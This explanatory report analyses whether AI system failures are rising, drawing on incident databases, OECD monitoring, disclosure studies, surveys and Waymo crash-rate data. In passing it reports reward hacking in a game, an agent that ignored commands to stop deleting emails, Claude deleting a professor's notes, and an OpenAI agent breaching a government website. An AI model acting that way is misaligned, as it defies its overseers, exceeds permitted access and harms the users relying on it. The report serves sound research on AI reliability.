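# How often AI-enabled systems fail in use, and why reported failures are growing

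## What counts as a failure, and the argument that failures will grow

AI-enabled systems are products and services in which a machine-learned model makes or influences decisions, and they sometimes fail in use. On the evening of October 20, 2025, software that scans school camera images for guns sent an alert about a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found a bag of chips, according to his account in The Baltimore Banner.

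Most of what went wrong that evening happened outside the model. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and three safety officials had reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that anyone zooming in on the image on a phone could easily miss the text message canceling the alert.

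Spokespeople for the school district and for Omnilert, the company that makes the detector, said the technology had worked as intended. Their claim is defensible if the system is only the detector, whose job is to pass doubtful images to a person. But an AI-enabled system also includes the software, people and procedures around the model, and this one sent armed officers to a student whom its own reviewers had already cleared. Four students sued in November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* says their complaint alleges negligence by the company and gaps in how officials passed on the cancellation.

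### Failures, incidents and rates

A failure occurs when a system does not do what its makers and operators intend, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's distinction between a failure, which is an event, and an error, which is a lasting condition that may lead to a failure. A face-recognition model that confuses two particular people contains an error from the day of its release, and it fails when one of them walks past a camera and is misidentified. More use therefore causes more failures from the errors already in a model, even if the model doesn't change.

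An incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a narrower definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes a near miss, an event that could have led to such harm but did not, as a "hazard". If the Kenwood principal had read the cancellation, the alert would have been a near miss, and two honest record-keepers could have disagreed about whether to count it.

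Neither definition requires a malfunction. The New Orleans traffic cameras that ticketed parked cars for speeding, a case Scott and Yampolskiy collected, did malfunction. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the front page of a public collection of such events, lists Incident 1697, in which a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. This was deliberate misuse that required no malfunction, so it is an incident but not a failure. Perset and Aranda also count intentional misuse as "use" of an AI system.

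Some lists also count systems that work as intended. Scott and Yampolskiy grade failures by human intention, from accidental to negligent, intentional and malicious, and include Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They acknowledge that the software has exactly its intended effect, but count it because many Western observers would consider that effect harmful. The effect may well be harmful, but the software has not failed under the definition above, and a list that includes such cases cannot show how often systems break.

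Comparing failure counts requires three more terms. Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could occur, such as miles driven or tasks run. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly over repeated use under stated conditions.

How reliable a system looks can depend on the unit of exposure. Baltimore County's gun detector monitors about 9,500 cameras, by the inspector general's count. It had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. That looks poor per alert, although some of the other alerts may have deserved a look without needing an officer, such as one about a toy gun. The detector's record could look excellent per hour of footage, because 9,500 cameras running around the clock would log 228,000 camera-hours every day. Both measures are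 valid, so a claim that a system has become more or less reliable means little without the unit.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts unintended failures into three types. Arnold and Toner credit this scheme to researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

Failures of robustness occur when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. Their main source is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. A model learns patterns from its training data that may not hold elsewhere. Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app for detecting skin cancer that millions of Americans download after it does very well in field tests. The app misses cancers on dark skin because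 its developers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe.

That story is invented, as are most of the scenarios in the brief, but Scott and Yampolskiy list a similar real case. A Chinese facial-recognition system for catching jaywalkers matched a woman's photograph on the side of a bus, which led to her being publicly shamed. Robustness also covers inputs that someone has tampered with. Researchers made image-recognition systems miss stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs, and such an attack on a real road would be both misuse and malfunction.

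A system can also fail on ordinary inputs because its designers have to express their goal as a rule, and the rule may capture only part of that goal. This is called a failure of specification. Social media companies set their recommendation software to maximize engagement; conspiracy theories and hate speech are engaging, so the software promoted them until the companies added patches. In an extreme form, known as reward hacking, a system satisfies the rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Arnold and Toner cite a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points. They expect testing to catch most, but not all, such behavior before release.

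In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Sometimes the system acts too fast for anyone to step in, or its interface doesn't show operators what they need to see. Sometimes operators trust the system too much to step in. In another of the brief's invented cases, software that routes New York's ambulances suddenly starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well before.

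Assurance doesn't quite fit with the other two types, since a lack of oversight need not cause a failure. It lets a failure with some other cause continue or go unexplained. Kenwood looks like a mixture of types. An unusual image set off the detector, and the people who canceled the alert could not stop the response. No one settled what the detector had reacted to. Omnilert's spokesperson pointed to the lighting, the coloration of the bag and the way the student held it, whereas the inspector general attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand.

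### How the argument developed

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made an early version of the argument that failures will grow, based on a list of past failures. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, they listed sixteen failures from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from the last two years of that period, and called the trend exponential. They predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious in proportion to the capability of AI.

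The list is weak evidence for that. It includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so it shows how varied failures are but not how often they happen. Contacts on Facebook and Twitter supplied Yampolskiy with examples, and they probably favored events that were fresh in their minds. The list also counts a champion-level Go program's loss of a single game as a failure. It does improve on many later tallies by excluding hacking and other intentional causes, which limits it to malfunctions.

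Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalize from these cases: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." This is hard to dispute, but it means only that the failure rate is above zero, which is much weaker than their prediction. If the rate stays constant, failures will increase only if people use the systems more, and if it falls, they may decrease. The prediction therefore also requires a claim about how the rate or the amount of use will change, and the paper offers only the link to capability.

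The gap matters less for the systems that worry them most. They argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, could be catastrophic and leave no second chance, so any failure rate above zero is too high. They also doubt that anyone could prove such a system safe, and expect it to be "probabilistically safe" at best. School cameras and taxis have only ever been probabilistically safe, so what matters for them is how likely they are to fail.

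Arnold and Toner shifted the argument from AI's capability to its use. They claim that accidents will become more common and more destructive as machine learning enters critical systems such as power plants, hospitals, financial markets and weapons. They compare AI with the space shuttle and nuclear power, which caused famous disasters while operating in only a few places. They expect AI to be used everywhere, and argue that even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur as systems encounter a wider range of conditions.

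Arnold and Toner also explain why better technology might not cancel this out. Developers cannot test a modern model exhaustively because there are too many possible inputs, and checking a sample of decisions gives little confidence about extreme cases. Competition pushes organizations to deploy before they are ready. Old models may stay in service long after better ones exist, much as old COBOL code still runs at airlines and stock exchanges. Arnold and Toner grant that technical progress and pressure from customers may make AI less accident-prone, but judge that these are "unlikely to do enough on their own". The argument that failures will grow depends on this judgment, which they do not support with measurements. The real accidents they list, including wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches, show that failures occur. Such arrests were still occurring five years later,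 when CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number in recent years at over a dozen. Without knowing how many searches the police ran, we cannot tell from that figure whether the technology had become better or worse.

By 2023, official publications also included the prediction that failures would grow. OECD (2023) wrote that a surge in incidents "can be expected" because so many sectors now use AI. This argument is based only on how widely AI is used.

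Williams and Scurrell (2026) make the most recent version of the argument, and they treat the growth as having already happened. Their paper, *The Watchtower Imperative*, mainly argues that developers test AI systems against an imagined typical adult and so miss harms to children, teenagers and older people. Yearly totals of reported incidents more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and in passing they interpret this rise as "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity", meaning that companies are releasing systems faster than anyone can establish that they are safe.

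Williams and Scurrell have evidence of a gap. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of organizations actively monitored the AI they had in production, and research finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. But they give these measurements for only one date, so they don't show that the gap is widening. They also don't report how much AI was used. The doubled totals are therefore consistent with their reading, but also with each system becoming safer while far more people used it. Their record also mixes failures with misuse. It includes a fraud that depended on the AI working well, in which a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

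They add that the totals are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. That is plausible, but underreporting distorts growth only when the share of incidents reported changes. If one incident in ten reaches the public every year, the reported total doubles exactly when the true total does.

### The argument in premises, and as a formula

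None of these authors lays the argument out step by step. Put together from their work, it runs as follows:

1. Every deployed system sometimes fails.
2. The use of AI-enabled systems is growing, including in critical systems.
3. The failure rate does not fall as fast as use grows.
4. It does not fall that fast because nobody can verify, before release, that a complex model is safe.
5. So failures become more frequent.

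The claim about verification is meant to explain why the failure rate should fall slowly, but the conclusion follows without it. A developer who can prove nothing about a model before release might still cut its failure rate quickly by fixing faults as users report them, or by having people check its output. Failures could also multiply for reasons unrelated to verification, for instance if operators skipped available tests.

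In this argument, "more frequent" means more failures per year across all use. It does not imply that any given use is more likely to go wrong.

Since what the public sees is reports, the full chain from use to headlines has four terms:

**reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that cause harm × share of those reported**

The terms multiply, so their changes multiply too. Suppose a service reads invoices and pays them automatically. Between its first year and a later one, its use quadruples and its failure rate halves. The share of failures that cause harm, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, stays the same, and journalists and regulators start to take notice.

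| | First year | Later year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices processed (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | × 4 |
| Failures per 1,000 invoices | 2 | 1 | × ½ |
| **Failures** | **2,000** | **4,000** | **× 2** |
| Share of failures that cause harm | 5% | 5% | none |
| Harmful failures | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Share of harmful failures reported | 10% | 30% | × 3 |
| **Reported incidents** | **10** | **60** | **× 6** |

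The risk of failure for a customer with one invoice has halved, but the service has twice as many failures in total, and six times as many incidents appear in the news. Someone who saw only the bottom row could not work out either of the other two changes.

Failures increase when use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In the example, use grew fourfold, so the rate would have had to fall to a quarter of its old value, 0.5 per 1,000, to keep failures at 2,000. At 0.4 per 1,000, there would have been 1,600 failures, fewer than at the start. If use grows by a fraction *g* each year and the failure rate falls by a fraction *d*, the number of failures is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) each year, and it stays constant when *d* = *g*/(1 + *g*). To offset 10% yearly growth in use, the failure rate must fall by about 9% a year. Growth of 50% requires a fall of a third, and growth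 of 100% requires a fall of half.

Growth in use can itself change the failure rate, which is probably the best argument for the third premise. New uses often bring new conditions. If the invoice service expands from printed English invoices to handwritten ones in a dozen languages, it runs into distribution shift. Its overall failure rate can then rise even while it improves on every type of invoice, because the harder types make up more of the work. But growth also brings in reports of faults that a small service would never have found, and money to fix them. Which effect is larger has to be measured separately for each kind of system.

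The formula covers only malfunctions. Misuse has no failure rate, because its frequency depends on how many people want to do harm, what the tools let them do and what obstacles they face. Greater reliability can even increase misuse, since a deepfake that glitches is of little use to a fraudster. A yearly total that includes stalking and fraud alongside false gun alerts can therefore rise while every system involved becomes more reliable. Some misuse does involve a failure, as when a safety filter lets through a request it was meant to refuse.

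## What the counts of reported incidents measure

One yearly count of AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. It had stayed below 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, takes these figures from the AI Incident Database. The count does not track failures, because it also includes other things and some failures are more likely to enter it than others.

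### How the records are made

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Editors decide whether AI was involved enough for an event to qualify, and they merge all reports of the same event into one numbered entry. Daniel Atherton, the editor who writes the database's quarterly summaries, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of that coverage reaches the database.

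Each entry adds one to the incident count, however many failures it covers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists Incident 1585, in which Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and Incident 1503, in which a name-reading system skipped and misannounced graduates at a community college in Arizona. Dividing the count by the amount of AI use would therefore not give a failure rate, even if that amount were known exactly.

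OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is mostly automated. Its data comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into one event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI model labels the events and writes a short explanation for each label. The monitor covers many languages and produces much higher counts. In Stanford HAI's chart, its count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

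Those monthly figures exclude hazards, but the running total on the monitor's front page includes them. That total had reached about 18,935 by November 2026. The hazard label is broad. Recent examples include Norway's limits on new data centers, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese optical parts, and a German official's forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Of the 17 newest entries at that time, six described no harm that had happened yet, and only two clearly described a malfunction. In one, Anthropic's assistant Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes. In the other, a faulty EU border-control system caused long airport queues.

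The running total is also unstable. The OECD page showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 17,048 roughly two days later, presumably because the software had merged or relabeled events. Subtracting one month's total from the next therefore doesn't give a reliable number of new events. Comparisons over several years have a similar problem, because the monitor used a different method before November 2024, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*.

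The MIT AI Risk Repository runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker's developers report that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and they advise treating the trends as indicative. The tracker is useful for breaking down the database's total, but it can't confirm that total because it collects no incidents of its own and so misses any that the database misses.

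### Malfunctions are a minority of entries

The database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and Atherton sorted them into ten groups by theme. The last column below roughly sorts those groups by whether an AI system malfunctioned, based on the entries' titles.

| Group | Entries | Mostly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | misuse |
| Political influence and propaganda | 25 | misuse |
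| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | misuse |
| Other fake media, privacy and identity cases | 12 | misuse |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 | malfunction |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | malfunction |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | mixed |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | mixed |
| Public-sector power and automated decisions | 8 | mixed |
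| Pricing, hiring and layoffs | 5 | mixed |
| **Total** | **148** | |

The four misuse groups contain 76 entries, but two of them are chatbot errors. In one, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, reportedly called an authentic video of Benjamin Netanyahu a deepfake. In the other, Grok and Google's Gemini misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard. That leaves 74 cases of fraud, deepfakes, propaganda and similar misuse, or half of the batch.

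Malfunctions are harder to count. The two malfunction groups and the two chatbot errors add up to 39 entries, or 26%. Adding every entry in the mixed groups would bring the share to 50%, which is too high because some of those entries aren't malfunctions. The agents group includes an agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, and a ransomware operation in which the AI apparently did what the criminals wanted. The chatbot group includes several people who asked ChatGPT for help in planning violence. Those count as failures only if the chatbot should have refused. Counting a little under half of the mixed entries as malfunctions puts the share at roughly a third.

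Another tally gives a similar picture for 2025. According to the news site TechRound, Cybernews reviewed the 346 incidents the database then held for that year and found that 179 involved deepfakes and that misuse was more common than technical faults. Public reports of some kinds of misuse are growing fast. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a site that logs cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, listed 80 reported attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 by November 17. The people who run the site caution that these numbers count only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up.

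The kinds of incidents reported have changed. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the shares for fraud and for intentionally caused incidents rose every year. About half of all incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

The number of malfunctions can rise even as their share of reported incidents falls. If malfunctions made up 30% of the 233 incidents in 2024 and 25% of the 362 in 2025, their number would have risen from about 70 to about 90. Because total incidents rose 55%, the number of malfunctions would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than 36%, for example from 30% to below 19%.

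The number of reported malfunctions very probably rose between 2021 and 2025. The database has fewer than 100 incidents of any kind for 2021 and 362 for 2025. If about a third of the 2025 incidents were malfunctions, as in the batch from 2026, that makes about 120, which is more than all the incidents recorded for 2021.

MIT's category of capability and robustness failures also leaves out some malfunctions. A chatbot that invents a court case has malfunctioned, but a classifier could reasonably file the event under false or misleading information. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* listed false or misleading information among the categories whose share was rising. So part of the decline in capability and robustness failures may be a change in the kind of malfunction that people report.

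### Late entries and deliberate searches

Editors number entries as they add them, so the numbering can be used to track the database's growth. They added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July 2026. By September 21 the numbering had reached 1697. Editors had added another 79 entries in a little over seven weeks, close to the pace from May to July.

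The counts use the date each incident was entered, and many of the incidents happened much earlier. Of the first 119 dated entries in the batch from May to July 2026, 41 are for incidents that happened in those three months, 31 for incidents from earlier in 2026, 37 for incidents from 2025, and 10 for incidents from before 2025. In September, the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used license-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. His arrest was in the news in 2022.

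Because some incidents are entered late, a year's total is too low when first published. The 37 late additions for 2025 equal about a tenth of the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI had reported for that year. Taken alone, this effect understates growth when a new year is compared with an older, more complete one. It probably also explains why Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025 rather than 362.

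The editors' choice of where to look has a less predictable effect. At least 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. One editor, Atherton, noticed fake videos around an election there and worked backward through local coverage to find earlier cases that foreign media had missed. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. Without the Kosovo entries, the share of misuse in the batch would drop from 50% to 44%.

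Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 had 7 entries for vehicles, robots and other physical systems, and the next one had 18. At least 13 of those 18 events happened before May, including several robotaxi incidents from 2025 and early 2026, so the increase does not show that robotaxis failed more often over the summer. Atherton counts autonomous vehicles among the clusters in the later roundup.

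The search in Kosovo was part of an effort to correct a known bias in the database's coverage. Stanford HAI notes that the coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent events because the database relies on people reading the news. In early 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans and found scams from 2023 and 2024 that used the faces of Croatian and Bulgarian public figures to sell medical products. Each such search makes the record more complete, but it also raises the count of reported incidents, even if incidents are not becoming more common.

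Press attention affects both collections. TIME reports Atherton's view that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *OECD's Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of attention while others fade or come and go. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more attention. This falling share, which the raw totals don't show, is weak evidence against the idea that AI is going wrong in a growing fraction of cases. It is weak because most AI news is about topics such as products and investment, and the amount of news can grow much faster or slower than the use of AI.

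### Failures that never become public

Companies often have reasons to keep quiet about failures, because an admission can damage their reputation, help competitors or invite lawsuits. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how much US-listed companies tell investors about incidents that are already public. They matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of the entries. They then searched the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, from the 12 months after each incident.

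The filings specifically mentioned four of the 307 incidents. They referred to three more only through a legal consequence, such as a case or an investigation. For 278 incidents, the filings contained general warnings about AI risk, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the type of harm. Most of the disclosed incidents had large costs or formal legal consequences, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi unit, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose more severe incidents, although seven disclosures are too few to show much of a pattern.

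Companies must tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so their silence does not mean that they broke the law. The study cannot estimate how many failures stay secret, because it started from incidents that had reached the press, but it shows that these filings add almost nothing to the press record. The database's editors also tried to get information from companies by tagging official responses to incidents, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that they had recorded very few.

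Companies may also fail to notice incidents in their own systems. In October 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had classed two of its newly disclosed incidents as critical, but had discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. A few weeks earlier, Axios had reported that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of episodes involving their AI agents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays the qualification that most were not known to have caused harm in the real world, so many would count as failures but not as incidents. Still, there were many times more episodes than there are entries in the whole AI Incident Database, and they became public only because the companies went looking and someone told a reporter.

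The totals are therefore almost certainly far too low. But the share of incidents that become public has probably been rising, because the press is watching more closely and searches now cover more languages. If so, the true number of incidents has grown more slowly than the reported number, though nobody has measured how much more slowly.

### What companies report when asked

Surveys don't depend on journalists to report incidents. In 2024 and 2025, Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents, using the OECD's definition. Stanford HAI reports that 8% said yes in both years. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between those years.

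Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that incidents increased, because affected organizations seemed to have more of them. The share of those organizations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. But the share that either had more than five incidents or gave no number also fell, from 28% to 21%.

The size of the increase depends on the remaining organizations. If they gave no number, the average among the others rose from roughly 2.5 incidents to 3.1, taking the middle of each range. If they had about eight incidents each, the average stayed at about 4.1. An increase is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish it. These percentages also describe only the 8% of organizations that reported any incident, so a few different answers could change them noticeably.

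The survey also leaves out China, and it includes only incidents that business leaders know about and are willing to admit. The share of organizations that rated their incident response as excellent fell to 18% in 2025, from 28%. Incidents may have become harder to handle, or managers may have learned how much they were missing.

The survey also counts organizations, not uses of AI, so a bank that runs one chatbot and a bank that runs two hundred models each count once. If the surveyed organizations used more AI in 2025 than in 2024, as seems likely, the steady 8% could mean that the failure rate per use fell or that organizations detected failures poorly.

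### What reporting laws will add

Laws could eventually provide better data than newspapers do. In November 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that no AI incident reporting scheme was yet in widespread use. The main general laws now are the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Both require developers to report incidents to authorities, but only the most serious ones, according to TIME.

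The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build with them. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to EU authorities, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A broader reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, would capture many more ordinary malfunctions. That duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

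California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A false gun alert at a school or an invented citation in a court filing would not qualify, so the reports will provide little information about everyday reliability.

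The United States has no general federal equivalent. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database like the existing ones for aviation incidents and medical device failures. Sean McGregor, who began the work behind the AI Incident Database in 2018, suggests in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that governments take a smaller first step and start with security incidents involving AI. Australia may go further and make rapid incident reporting mandatory. Its prime minister announced a regulator to do this in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website.

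New legal duties to report incidents will probably make the number of reports jump at first, even if the systems don't change. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields in which the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on who had to report and whether they could do so without punishment. A jump in the first years after a law takes effect would therefore be weak evidence that systems are becoming less reliable.

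Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to publish how much people use their systems, so even if every company complied fully, the incident counts would not show how often the systems fail per use. Companies usually have this information, since they log requests and bill customers for them. A regulator could ask for the number of uses and incidents for each type of task, then calculate a failure rate. Self-driving cars come closest to this today, because researchers can compare mandatory crash reports with the miles the cars have driven.

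## Self-driving cars: more incidents, but fewer crashes per mile than human drivers

Driving is the best available test of whether failures grow faster than use. Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

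NHTSA's Standing General Order created the reporting duty in 2021, mainly to track defects and enforce recalls rather than to support research. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, notes that until a 2025 amendment, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers rarely report such incidents. In about 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing a raw count of reported crashes with police statistics on human drivers would therefore make self-driving cars look much worse than people, so researchers compare only crashes that injure someone or that a driver would normally report.

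Crash rates are also an imperfect measure of failure because they track harm. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. This counts as a crash with an injury whether or not a better driver could have stopped in time. Crash rates also miss most failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

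### Waymo's rate and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers on the same streets. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a rate 95% lower than its estimate for human drivers.

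The human crash rate is an estimate. Waymo's researchers calculate it from police crash records and state estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own cars' miles, so its rate is crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in those crashes. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would understate the human rate by about 40%.

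The last adjustment accounts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. It raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on national data, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

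Waymo has an interest in the result. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download its list of crashes and match it to the federal reports, but the mileage figures come only from Waymo.

One objection to the benchmark is that it includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that these drivers are on the road now, so they belong in any estimate of its cars' effect. That is fair, but a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age explains very little of the gap. There is no similar figure for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

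Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also 82% below the benchmark. Robotaxis often travel empty between rides, which could lower their injury rate because there is nobody inside to hurt, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

The advantage varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so the figures don't show how often its car was hit from behind.

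### The independent estimate

IIHS studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles. It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

Waymo raises the human figure to allow for crashes that people don't report, whereas IIHS researchers removed driverless crashes that a person would not have reported. They first discarded hundreds of duplicate records, then events in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes across all companies. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of these to the police. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

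Waymo accounted for 89 of the remaining crashes. In 64 of them the car had no human driver, a rate of about 1.3 per million driverless miles. Those judgments are open to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because Waymo would have needed about 200 driverless crashes to match the human rate. IIHS also notes that people fail to report around half of all crashes, including many that they should report. Police records therefore understate human crashes, so 68% probably underestimates Waymo's advantage.

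The two headline figures differ mainly because IIHS's 68% covers all crashes that a person would report, including those that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% covers only injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%. Their results by city agree less closely.

| | IIHS: reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
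| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| **All cities studied** | **68% lower** | **82% lower** |

The independent estimate is more favorable in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The Austin result is weak evidence because the sample was small and Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024.

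San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo's rate there, 0.67, equals its average, so the 90% reduction comes from an unusually high benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 73% below the Los Angeles benchmark of 2.49. Human drivers may crash that often in the dense San Francisco neighborhoods where Waymo is busiest. The city may also have many minor collisions that IIHS counted but that injured nobody. I would not rely on either San Francisco figure by itself, but both are below the human rate.

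### A rising total at a steady rate

An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page covers the period up to December 2025. Multiplying miles by the crash rate gives the number of injury crashes at each date.

| | Through December 2025 | Through June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 271.3 million | +59% |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.67 | −6% |
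| **Injury crashes** | **about 121** | **about 182** | **+50%** |
| Expected from human drivers over the same miles | about 666 | about 1,023 | +54% |

Waymo's earlier figures leave out Atlanta, where its cars had not yet driven enough for a comparison. Atlanta adds about 7 crashes to the June total. In the four cities in both editions, crashes rose 44%, from about 121 to 175, while miles rose 54%. The June rate is 0.67 with or without Atlanta.

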